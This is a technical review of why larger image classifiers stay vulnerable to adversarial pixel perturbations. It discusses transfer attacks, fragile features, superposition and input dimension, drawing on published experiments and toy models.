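Scoring networks on their worst result over many altered copies of each photograph can hide a real improvement. Suppose that a small network mislabels one altered copy in 1,000, and a large network one in 2,000. With a single fixed copy per photograph, they score 99.9% and 99.95%. If an attacker can try 10,000 unrelated copies of each photograph, the small network labels every copy correctly for only $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%, of photographs, and the large one for about 0.7%. Both scores are now close to zero, even though the large network has half the error rate. PGD finds rare failures much faster than this because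 it follows gradients instead of drawing copies at random.

### Freezing the perturbations

If the search is what cancels the benefit of scale, the benefit should return when someone freezes the perturbations and gives the same ones to every network. A transfer attack does this. Let $\delta_g(x)$ be the perturbation that an attacker computed on a source network $g$. The accuracy of $f$ on the frozen images is

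$$T_g(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta_g(x))=y\big]$$

$T_g(f)$ is again an average over fixed images. The minimum in $R_\epsilon(f)$ covers $\delta_g(x)$ along with other changes, so $R_\epsilon(f)\le T_g(f)$ for every source network $g$.

Accuracy rose with model size under Orhan's transfer attack but not under 50 steps of PGD, which fits the prediction. The fixed perturbations were effective at least against the model used to generate them, a smaller ResNeXt whose accuracy fell below 10% even at a perturbation size of about 2.6/255.

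Most of that gain, however, came with the change in training images. The ImageNet-trained network kept 88% of its clean accuracy, the same architecture with Instagram training kept 95%, and the widest network kept 97%. The almost tenfold increase in parameters added less than two points.

Size also helps little when the source and target are closely related, like ViT-B and ViT-L in the tests by Mahmood and colleagues. In transfer tests by Liu and colleagues at 8/255, perturbations made on ConvNeXts fooled other networks much more often than those from any other family. A frozen set of perturbations therefore has the same defect as ImageNet-A, in that the score partly measures how much a network resembles the one used to make the test.

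### Filtering the photographs again

If we instead choose the photographs separately for each network, then $f = f_0$ in the first formula and the score is exactly zero. ResNet-50 and CLIP both come close to this, with ResNet-50 scoring 0.1% on ImageNet-A in ARES-Bench and CLIP scoring 2% on ImageNet-Hard. Repeating the filtering with Swin-L would lower its score from 61.0% to about zero without any change to the network.

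The two tests give different results partly because of how they are run. Researchers test each new network on the same photographs from 2019, but they rerun the pixel attack on each one. If they had also reused the perturbations from 2019, they would probably have reported progress on both tests.

A test aimed at a particular network does not always reduce its accuracy to zero, which limits the comparison. Refiltering gives zero to every network that makes any mistakes, whether it is right on 10% or 99% of the candidate photographs. But the adversarially trained Swin-L kept 62.3% accuracy at 4/255 against AutoAttack, which searches that network as thoroughly as it does any other.

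Someone who refilters a test set can discard every photograph the network classifies correctly, while an attacker has to use the photographs given and can change each pixel only slightly. Near-zero robust accuracy therefore requires almost every image to have a misclassified version within the perturbation budget. This is a much stronger condition than the existence of some failures somewhere, and the difference between fixed and searched tests does not explain why networks meet it.

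### What a failure costs to find

A refiltered set scores zero however rare the failures are, but they become more expensive to collect. If a network gets a share $q_f$ of the candidate photographs wrong, then collecting $n$ failures takes on average

$$N = \frac{n}{q_f}$$

candidates. A network that halves its error rate doubles the number of photographs someone must look through. This is why the ImageNet-A team had to look beyond ImageNet's own test set.

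The same count works for a pixel attack, where $q_f$ is the share of images the network gets wrong after the attack. The table gives the average number of images tried per failure for three sizes of Swin. The accuracies come from Liu and colleagues, except in the AutoAttack row at 0.26/255, where they come from Shao and colleagues. The Swin copies that Shao and colleagues tested had slightly different parameter counts and may have been pretrained differently.

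| Images tried per failure | Swin-S | Swin-B | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs, pretrained | 5.99 | 6.71 | 7.30 |
| ImageNet-A, pretrained | 1.78 | 2.07 | 2.56 |
| AutoAttack at 0.26/255, no adversarial training | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| AutoAttack at 4/255, adversarially trained | 2.25 | 2.34 | 2.65 |

As the networks grew, natural failures became about a fifth rarer on ordinary photographs and two-fifths rarer on ImageNet-A, but pixel perturbations that cause failures did not become harder to find. Even with a perturbation of a quarter of a pixel step, an attacker succeeds on nearly every image at all three network sizes, and at 4/255 the success rate would be essentially 100%. After adversarial training, attacks are harder, and they get harder as networks grow, so a larger network can resist a gradient search better than a smaller one.

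Some of the natural failures come from faulty labels. ImageNet-Real, a relabelled version of the validation set, accepts several labels where a picture shows several things. Liu and colleagues measured errors of 17.4% for ResNet-50 and 10.4% for Swin-L on ImageNet-Real, compared with 24.1% and 13.7% under the original labels, so about a quarter of each network's apparent mistakes disappear. Finding a genuine failure takes, on average, about six photographs for ResNet-50 and about ten for Swin-L.

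The ImageNet-A counts allow a rough estimate of how often ResNet-50 and Swin-L would both misclassify a photograph. About one dragonfly photograph in nine got past the ResNet-50 filter, and Swin-L is wrong on 39% of ImageNet-A. If the hand-picked photographs in ImageNet-A were typical of all those that got past the filter, both networks would misclassify about one dragonfly photograph in 23. Swin-L alone should fail somewhat more often, since it also gets some photographs wrong that ResNet-50 gets right. This estimate extrapolates from one category and one filter. A proper measurement would run networks of several sizes on the same unfiltered pool and count the failures of each.

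Searching against each model also takes computation, but the amount has stayed small. In tests by Su and colleagues, the iterative attack reached a high success rate within ten steps on all 18 networks, which ranged from 0.5 to 144 million parameters, even though it had to produce a particular wrong label. A single step succeeded less than 3% of the time. Attacks on Orhan's Instagram-trained networks needed more than ten steps but no more than fifty. Each step takes more computation on a larger network, roughly in proportion to the computation needed to run it.

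Howe and colleagues compared the attacker's computation with the defender's for language models. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, they found that extra attack computation currently outpaces improvements in defence when model size is fixed, but that larger models scale more favourably for the defender, who might eventually gain the advantage. Their analysis covers defended models too, so it does not imply that attacking standard-trained image classifiers will come to require a lot of computation.

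### Whether the kind of input matters more

A sceptic could argue that scale doesn't help against attacks because of the kind of input, not because the input comes from a search against each model. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs, many with small or badly placed objects, while PGD makes faint patterns that no camera would record. Larger networks and larger training sets may teach a classifier about odd photographs but nothing about those patterns.

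The best evidence that larger networks are more robust comes from pixel changes not aimed at any particular network, such as the noise and blur in ImageNet-C. Liu and colleagues scored each network on that set as 100% minus its error relative to AlexNet's, so higher is better. The score rose from 23.3% to 30.7% between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, from 50.5% to 55.4% between the smallest and largest standard-trained ConvNeXts, and from 47.1% to 65.3% across the pretrained ViTs. XCiT was an exception, staying at about 50% at all three sizes.

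Orhan also ran ImageNet-P, which is even closer to an attack. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 gradually changing frames, for example by rotating it slightly, and measures how often the predicted label flips. Relative to AlexNet, the flip rate was 46.1% for the ImageNet-trained ResNeXt, 38.8% for the same architecture with Instagram training, and 27.8% for the widest network. Scale does make classifiers steadier under small pixel changes that are fixed in advance.

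Gilmer and others (2019), whom Orhan cites, argue that errors on corrupted images and adversarial errors are the average and worst cases of the same sensitivity, so reducing one should reduce the other. Orhan's 50-step attack used too large a perturbation budget to test this.

The reply is incomplete because blur and rotation are not adversarial patterns. Transferred perturbations come closest to those, but the choice of source network confounds their results. The remaining combination is a search among changes that look natural. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) cut a convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10% by shifting only hue and saturation. Under random colour changes, the ImageNet classifiers in the 36-network study usually lost less than a tenth of their correct answers. The datasets and the size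 of the shifts differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The same study found a similar pattern with preset masks, as most of the largest networks failed badly on whichever mask was worst for them. Searching for each model's worst case seems to undo much of the benefit of scale, even when people can plainly see the changes.

Changes in viewpoint offer a cleaner test. Liu and colleagues' benchmark includes ImageNet-V, 10,000 pictures of three-dimensional objects from angles that an attack method chose to cause mistakes. Accuracy rose from 16.6% to 25.5% across the three pretrained ViTs, and no network in the benchmark exceeded 27.3%. But the angles were the same for every network, so ImageNet-V is a fixed set too. Repeating the search against each ViT would show whether the nine-point gain holds when natural inputs are chosen to fool each model.

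## Fragile features that standard training rewards

The training objective may explain why almost every image has a misclassified version within the perturbation budget. Many patterns in images weakly predict the label, and tiny pixel changes can reverse some of them. Standard training lowers the average loss on unaltered images, so it uses any pattern that helps do that, even if an attacker could easily reverse it.

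### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a small problem in which this can be calculated exactly. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A reliable feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

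Averaging $d$ weak features reduces the noise variance to $1/d$, so the sign of the mean is correct with probability $\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For 10,000 weak features this is $\Phi(3)$, or 99.87%, compared with 95% for the reliable feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can shift each weak feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and the average of the weak features is then correct only 0.13% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the reliable feature $x_1$, whose value is +1 or −1, so a classifier that used only $x_1$ would still score 95%.

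Standard training has no reason to prefer that classifier. The rule with the fewest errors on unaltered data weighs all the evidence and predicts the sign of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)\,x_1 + \eta\sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

The table shows how this rule performs as the number of weak features grows, with $\eta = 0.03$ and an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06.

| Weak features | Clean accuracy | Accuracy where the reliable feature is wrong | Accuracy under attack |
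|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 95.8% | 27.3% | 69.1% |
| 2,500 | 97.9% | 69.8% | 28.7% |
| 5,000 | 99.4% | 92.3% | 7.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The third column is a small analogue of ImageNet-A, covering only the cases that a simpler classifier, one that uses only $x_1$, gets wrong. Using the weak features raises accuracy on those cases from zero to nearly 100%, but it lowers accuracy under attack from 95% to almost zero.

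No cleverer rule escapes this. Consider an attacked example whose reliable feature is correct. Its reliable feature points one way and its weak features point the other, so it looks exactly like an unaltered example of the opposite class whose reliable feature happens to be wrong. A classifier that gets the unaltered example right must get the attacked one wrong, and there are 19 times as many of the attacked kind. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

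$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

at this budget. A clean accuracy of 99% thus allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. The limit comes from the data distribution, so neither a larger classifier nor unlimited training data would lift it. Adversarial training changes the goal. For linear classifiers, they prove that it leads to a rule that ignores the weak features and scores 95% with or without an attack, at any budget below 1.

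Once the weak features dominate, moving each of them by about $\eta$ changes the label of a typical example, whether there are 10,000 of them or a million. Adding more weak features therefore keeps reducing clean error but barely changes the smallest perturbation needed to flip the label. ImageNet networks showed a similar pattern as they grew.

The top row of the table shows a simple classifier that resists attack, but it has no counterpart among standard-trained ImageNet networks, since even the small ones have robust accuracy near zero at 4/255. The model also assumes that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, yet people seem to be both when classifying photographs. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile patterns. They add that networks may rely on such patterns even where a robust and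 accurate alternative exists.

The same behaviour also appeared in real data, in a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. A classifier trained in the standard way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

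### Training sets with only robust or only fragile features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph the way the toy model does. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore altered the training images and measured what networks learned from them. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

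$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of permitted perturbations. Useful features that fail the second condition are the fragile ones, which they call non-robust.

They first tried to remove the fragile features from CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and took its last layer before the logits, $g$, as a list of the features it used. For each training image $x$ they started from a different, randomly chosen training image and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until the network's features matched those of $x$:

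$$\min_{x_r}\;\big\|g(x_r) - g(x)\big\|_2$$

The researchers gave the resulting image $x_r$ the label of $x$. Features that the robust network ignored came mostly from the random starting image, so they no longer predicted the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard-trained network. They then trained new networks on each altered set in the standard way and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

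| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images matched to a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images matched to a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2.3/255. Standard training on the dataset matched to the robust network gave substantial robustness without any attacks during training, though much less than adversarial training did. Ilyas and colleagues attacked a network trained on a variant of this dataset with up to 2,500 steps of PGD. Its robust accuracy levelled off near 48% at the smaller budget, so the measured robustness wasn't due to the attack being too short.

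Their other experiment kept only the fragile features. They took a standard-trained network, chose a wrong label $t$ for each training image, and altered the image with 100 steps of PGD, within an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network return $t$. They then stored the altered image with $t$ as its label. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled as a cat. In one version $t$ was random. In the other, all images of a class got the same wrong label, so their visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

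| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine broad ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

These are accuracies on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, where guessing would score about 10%. The networks were never trained on a correctly labelled image, so they must have learned from the perturbations.

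In the fixed-label version, a network that learned the visible content of the training images would return the shifted label for each test image. The trained network returned the shifted label for only 16.2% of test images and the correct label for 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 65.5% for the shifted label and 5.8% for the correct one. Perturbations that fool a standard-trained network therefore contain patterns that help classify ordinary images, and perturbations computed on a robust network contain far fewer of them.

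This would also explain why altered images fool networks other than the one they target, because two networks trained on similar data probably learn many of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label images and found that perturbations from the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images.

### From fragile features to scale

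The explanation can be extended to larger models, but this step is an inference. A larger network can represent more patterns, and a larger training set makes it easier to tell a weak pattern from noise. Both should help with unusual photographs. If a photograph shows a hummingbird feeder but no bird, a network that uses hundreds of other cues can outweigh the feeder, just as the weak features outweigh $x_1$ in the toy model. But nothing in the loss discourages a network from using a cue just because a change of 1/255 could reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues write that vulnerability will remain an issue unless training explicitly discourages such features.

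Neither they nor Tsipras and colleagues set out to measure the effect of model size. In the closest experiment, Tsipras and colleagues varied the number of training images, comparing standard and adversarial training on growing portions of three datasets. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it on the full datasets. This would be expected if a standard-trained network needs many examples to learn the weak patterns that adversarial training prevents networks from using.

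Evidence from large networks is less direct. ResNet-50s pretrained on Instagram pictures became more accurate on clean images and slightly less robust at very small perturbation budgets, which is consistent with standard training rewarding fragile features. The convolutional networks' sensitivity to fine patterns is also consistent with this. Adversarially trained networks also lose accuracy on ImageNet-A, though probably no more than their lower clean accuracy would predict. But pretraining made the plain vision transformers a little more robust at some budgets, and Stutz and colleagues used more data to raise the accuracy of small networks without making them easier to attack.

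One weakness of the explanation is that it fits all of these results. It implies that scale gives no systematic protection, so small effects in either direction are compatible with it. A sharper test would be to train one architecture at several sizes on the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues. If larger networks make more use of fragile features, their accuracy on ordinary test images should rise with size. Comparing this with their accuracy on robust features alone would show whether the use of fragile or robust features grows faster. No one seems to have published such a test.

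### The published discussion of 2019

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies, three months after it appeared. Some commenters questioned whether the perturbations had taught the networks fragile features.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations in the relabelled training sets also carried faint traces of robust features. When the wrong label is chosen at random, the original image's robust features don't predict it, but an attack towards "cat" might add a slight hint of a real cat's shape, and a network could learn from thousands of such hints. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only ten provably robust features. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it scored 23.5% after training on the random-label version, well above chance, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-label version, below chance. (Goh compares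 the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure is for the ImageNet groups. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) The random-label result therefore overstates what fragile features can do alone. The 43.7% from the fixed-label version is much stronger evidence, because the robust features in that set predict the wrong class.

A different objection is that the definition is too broad. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that a useful robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one can also count as "useful and non-robust", since an attacker could reverse the mixture by changing only its useless part. But if such mixtures were the main explanation, a network trained on the fixed-label images would have attached the useful part to the wrong label and failed on ordinary test images. It did not fail, so the experiment rules this explanation out.

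The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who found perturbations that teach a new network nothing. Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten others as a reference group, and then searched for changes that fooled the target while the ten others still gave the right label:

$$\min_{x'}\; L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x', y)\big]$$

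Here $f$ is the target network, $f_i$ are the ten other networks, $t$ is the wrong label and $y$ is the right one. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its last two columns come from repeating the fixed-label experiment with each kind of perturbation.

| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a newly trained network | Correct label after training on the attacks | Shifted label after training on the attacks |
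|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the target network almost as reliably as PGD but hardly affect other networks. A network trained on them learns to associate the visible content with the shifted labels. The perturbations seem to exploit quirks of one trained network rather than patterns in the data.

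Nakkiran also built a dataset without any fragile features. Each picture is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule tells the two kinds apart even when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these pictures was not robust. It had trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, and a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on nearly every test picture. Stopping training after one pass over the data gave a robust network.

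Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They claimed that a network without any peculiarities of its own would still be vulnerable, because the data contain useful patterns that an attacker can reverse. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks and do not help a network learn to classify when used as training data, which supports their account of transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots of one particular set of parameters without adding or removing features of the data.

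Fragile features explain some of the vulnerability of standard-trained networks, but the experiments do not show how much. A network that avoided all of them could still have near-zero robust accuracy, as Nakkiran's example with black and white squares illustrates. Making a network larger doesn't obviously remove this kind of flaw, since a larger network can fit wrong labels at least as easily as a smaller one.

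### Do fragile features help other ways of learning?

Ilyas and colleagues used only supervised learning in their experiments, training networks on labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the same features would help a network that learns from images alone. They rebuilt the two training sets, one matched to robust networks and one to standard-trained networks. They then trained on each with labels and with three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning (the approach behind MoCo v3), a masked autoencoder (MAE), and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images.

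They then fitted a linear classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, this ratio for the fragile features was 0.645 with supervised learning and 0.141 with the diffusion model. For the robust features, the ratios were 0.880 and 0.861, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.307 for the fragile features and 0.791 for the robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even with the same architecture.

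Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and capture nothing real about the images. The results support the first claim better than the second. The fixed-label experiment shows that these features predict labels on images the network has never seen, so they do reflect something in the data. They may be of little use to a method that fills in missing patches because such faint patterns barely affect how the picture looks.

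This dispute has limited relevance to standard-trained classifiers because they mostly learn from labels, and their training will find shortcuts that predict those labels. Pretraining without labels evidently has weaknesses of its own. For networks pretrained this way on ordinary images, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.00% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The DINOv2 encoders, which also trained without labels, failed completely under PGD at 3/255.

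Li and colleagues also questioned the robust training set, whose images have had fragile features removed. A network trained on it in the standard way kept 14.35% accuracy against 1,000 steps of PGD at 4/255 and 12.37% against AutoAttack, far below the 48% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Part of the gap comes from the larger perturbations in these tests. Changing every pixel value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 0.87, more than three times the limit of 0.25 used for the 48% figure. When Li and colleagues built the set from a supervised network and trained on it with the other methods, the lowest accuracy under attack was 0.23%. Removing fragile features from the images therefore gives some robustness, but far less than adversarial training does, and the amount depends on how the network is then trained.

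### Features that share directions

A newer account attributes the fragility to how a network stores its features. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, and the output as a weighted sum of the active features' directions. A layer with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are inactive on most pictures, the layer can store more than $m$ of them in overlapping directions with some interference, an arrangement called superposition.

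The interference is small on ordinary pictures and can be large under attack. Suppose the layer stores $k$ features in random directions, whose overlaps are typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$. If $s$ features are active on an ordinary picture with strength 1 and random signs, their combined interference with any other feature is about $\sqrt{s/m}$. An attacker who can nudge every stored feature, with a total L2 length of $\rho$, can choose the signs so that all the contributions add up:

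$$\text{typical} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s}{m}}, \qquad \text{worst case} \approx \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

With 1,000 dimensions, 10,000 features and 20 active at a time, the typical interference is 0.14 and the worst-case interference is $3.2\rho$. Quadrupling both the dimensions and the features, with 20 still active, halves the typical interference to 0.07 but leaves the worst case at $3.2\rho$. If larger networks use their extra dimensions to represent proportionally more features, they will make fewer mistakes on natural photographs but be just as easy to attack.

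This calculation is idealised, but small experiments support its main quantity, the number of features per dimension, $k/m$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes tiny networks trained to compress many features into few dimensions and then reconstruct them. Their vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following $k/m$. The paper makes no firm claim about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

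Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was active because rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability to perturbations with 10% of the average input norm rose with superposition, except for one dip where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and the standard-trained networks had about twice as much overlap between features as the adversarially trained ones. Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the trend.

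Their evidence from a real image classifier is weaker. Nobody can count the features in a ResNet-18, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features chosen from a long list. Rebuilding worked better for ResNet-18s adversarially trained against larger L2 budgets. They take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause, but robust networks may also have simpler outputs that vary along fewer dimensions, which would be easier to rebuild however the features are stored. Since no method can directly add or remove superposition in a real network, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not whether superposition affects robustness.

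The account also suggests a different explanation of the relabelling experiment. A perturbation towards "cat" would activate many unrelated features that overlap with the cat features, and a new network could learn something useful from them because the features themselves are real. That would explain how noise-like perturbations could lead to the 43.7% accuracy, though it leaves open why a second network, which would have packed its features differently, should benefit. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues for a similar mechanism using toy models and public datasets. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, a formula for how an attack could exploit overlapping directions does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

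The toy model of Tsipras and colleagues and the superposition account imply different effects of network width. If the fragility comes from the data, as in the toy model, a wider network should remain as vulnerable because the fragile patterns are still there and still useful. If it comes from packing many features into fewer dimensions, as in the superposition account, a network that grew wider without learning more features should become harder to attack. Gorton and Lewis used a single architecture for their real networks, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A direct test would be to measure features per dimension and robust accuracy at budgets below 1/255 across several widths of one standard-trained classifier.

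## Input dimension, smoothness and model capacity

A classifier can be easy to attack even if it uses no fragile features and does not crowd its features into too few dimensions. In the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output, and a larger network does not automatically reduce that sum. Later work connected the argument to image size, random noise and the number of parameters.

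### Adding up 150,528 small changes

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products to get a score. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose every weight has the same magnitude $m$, some positive and some negative. For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation exactly. With a budget of 1/255, it changes the score by

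$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{150{,}528}{255}\,m \approx 590\,m$$

If the signs of the shifts are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is

$$\epsilon\, m\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 1.5\,m$$

The worst perturbation is therefore 388 times as effective as a random one of the same size. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values and does not depend on $m$.

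Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the damage an attacker can do grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this to the square root of $d$, because a unit with more inputs usually has smaller weights. Training usually starts from random weights with variance proportional to $1/d$, which keeps a unit's output at a steady size. If the average weight magnitude is $m = 1/\sqrt{d}$, the worst change in the score is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$.

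| Picture | Inputs $d$ | Random signs, weights $m$ | Worst case, weights $m$ | Worst case, weights $1/\sqrt{d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.22$m$ | 12$m$ | 0.22 |
| 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1.5$m$ | 590$m$ | 1.5 |
| 384 by 384 pixels | 442,368 | 2.6$m$ | 1,735$m$ | 2.6 |

When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, such a unit's score on an unaltered image typically has a magnitude of 1 or less. For images 224 pixels on a side, changing every pixel value by one step is therefore enough to flip the score's sign.

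Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved a similar result for deep networks. To a first approximation, an attack within an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient:

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1, \qquad \|\nabla_x L\|_1 \propto \sqrt{d}$$

The second expression does not include the number of layers or their widths. A wider or deeper network has more paths from each pixel to the output, but its initial weights are smaller, and the two effects cancel. On this account, making a network larger does not by itself make its output less sensitive to the input.

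The proof assumes that the weights are random and uncorrelated, with a mean of zero and a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. It also assumes that each hidden unit is inactive for half of its inputs, whatever its weights, and that every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output. These assumptions describe a network before training. They cover plain stacks of convolutional and fully connected layers but exclude ResNets, whose shortcuts violate the variance assumption. The theorem also excludes transformers because it allows only linear connections between units.

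To test whether the pattern survives training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the gradient sum grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, so the networks became easier to attack with PGD at 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2/255. The enlarged images contain no new information, but an attacker can change each copied pixel separately. A network that averaged the copies would cancel this advantage. Strong enough adversarial training had about that effect, but standard training did not.

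The dependence on image size also appeared in images with real detail, ImageNet photographs from 12 broad classes shrunk to different sizes. Larger classifiers often take larger images, so higher resolution could offset part of any robustness they gain from having more parameters.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear argument. A ReLU network, whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, is made of many linear pieces joined together. The paper reports that a photograph and its attacked version lie on different pieces, and that a line in the direction of the attack crosses more pieces than a line in a random direction. It concludes that adversarial examples come from unusually non-linear directions.

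The number of pieces does not measure how much the slope changes between them, however, and many pieces with similar slopes can behave almost like one. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the average gradient size almost determined how easily an attack succeeded at about 1.3/255, whichever training method they used. The linear approximation is less accurate for larger perturbations. A single step would be the best attack on a linear function, but against Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 at 4/255, repeated steps were far more effective than one.

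### From errors in noise to the nearest mistake

Large standard-trained networks cope better with noise and blur than small ones, as Orhan and Liu and colleagues measured. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out what such gains imply for an attacker. Suppose the decision boundary near a photograph is flat. Add Gaussian noise to the photograph, an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. The distance from the clean photograph to the boundary, in the L2 norm, is then

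$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 1% errors at $\sigma = 0.1$, the boundary is only 0.23 away. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise itself has a length of about 39, so the nearest mistake is some 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The gap is this wide because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, while an attacker moves straight towards it.

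The last column of the table gives the size of the change to each pixel value when the change is spread evenly over all of them. This is the smallest L-infinity budget that could reach the boundary, and it is enough when the boundary is equally sensitive to every pixel value.

| Errors in noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ | Distance to the boundary | Change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.08/255 |
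| 1% | 0.23 | 0.15/255 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.20/255 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 0.24/255 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 | 0.31/255 |

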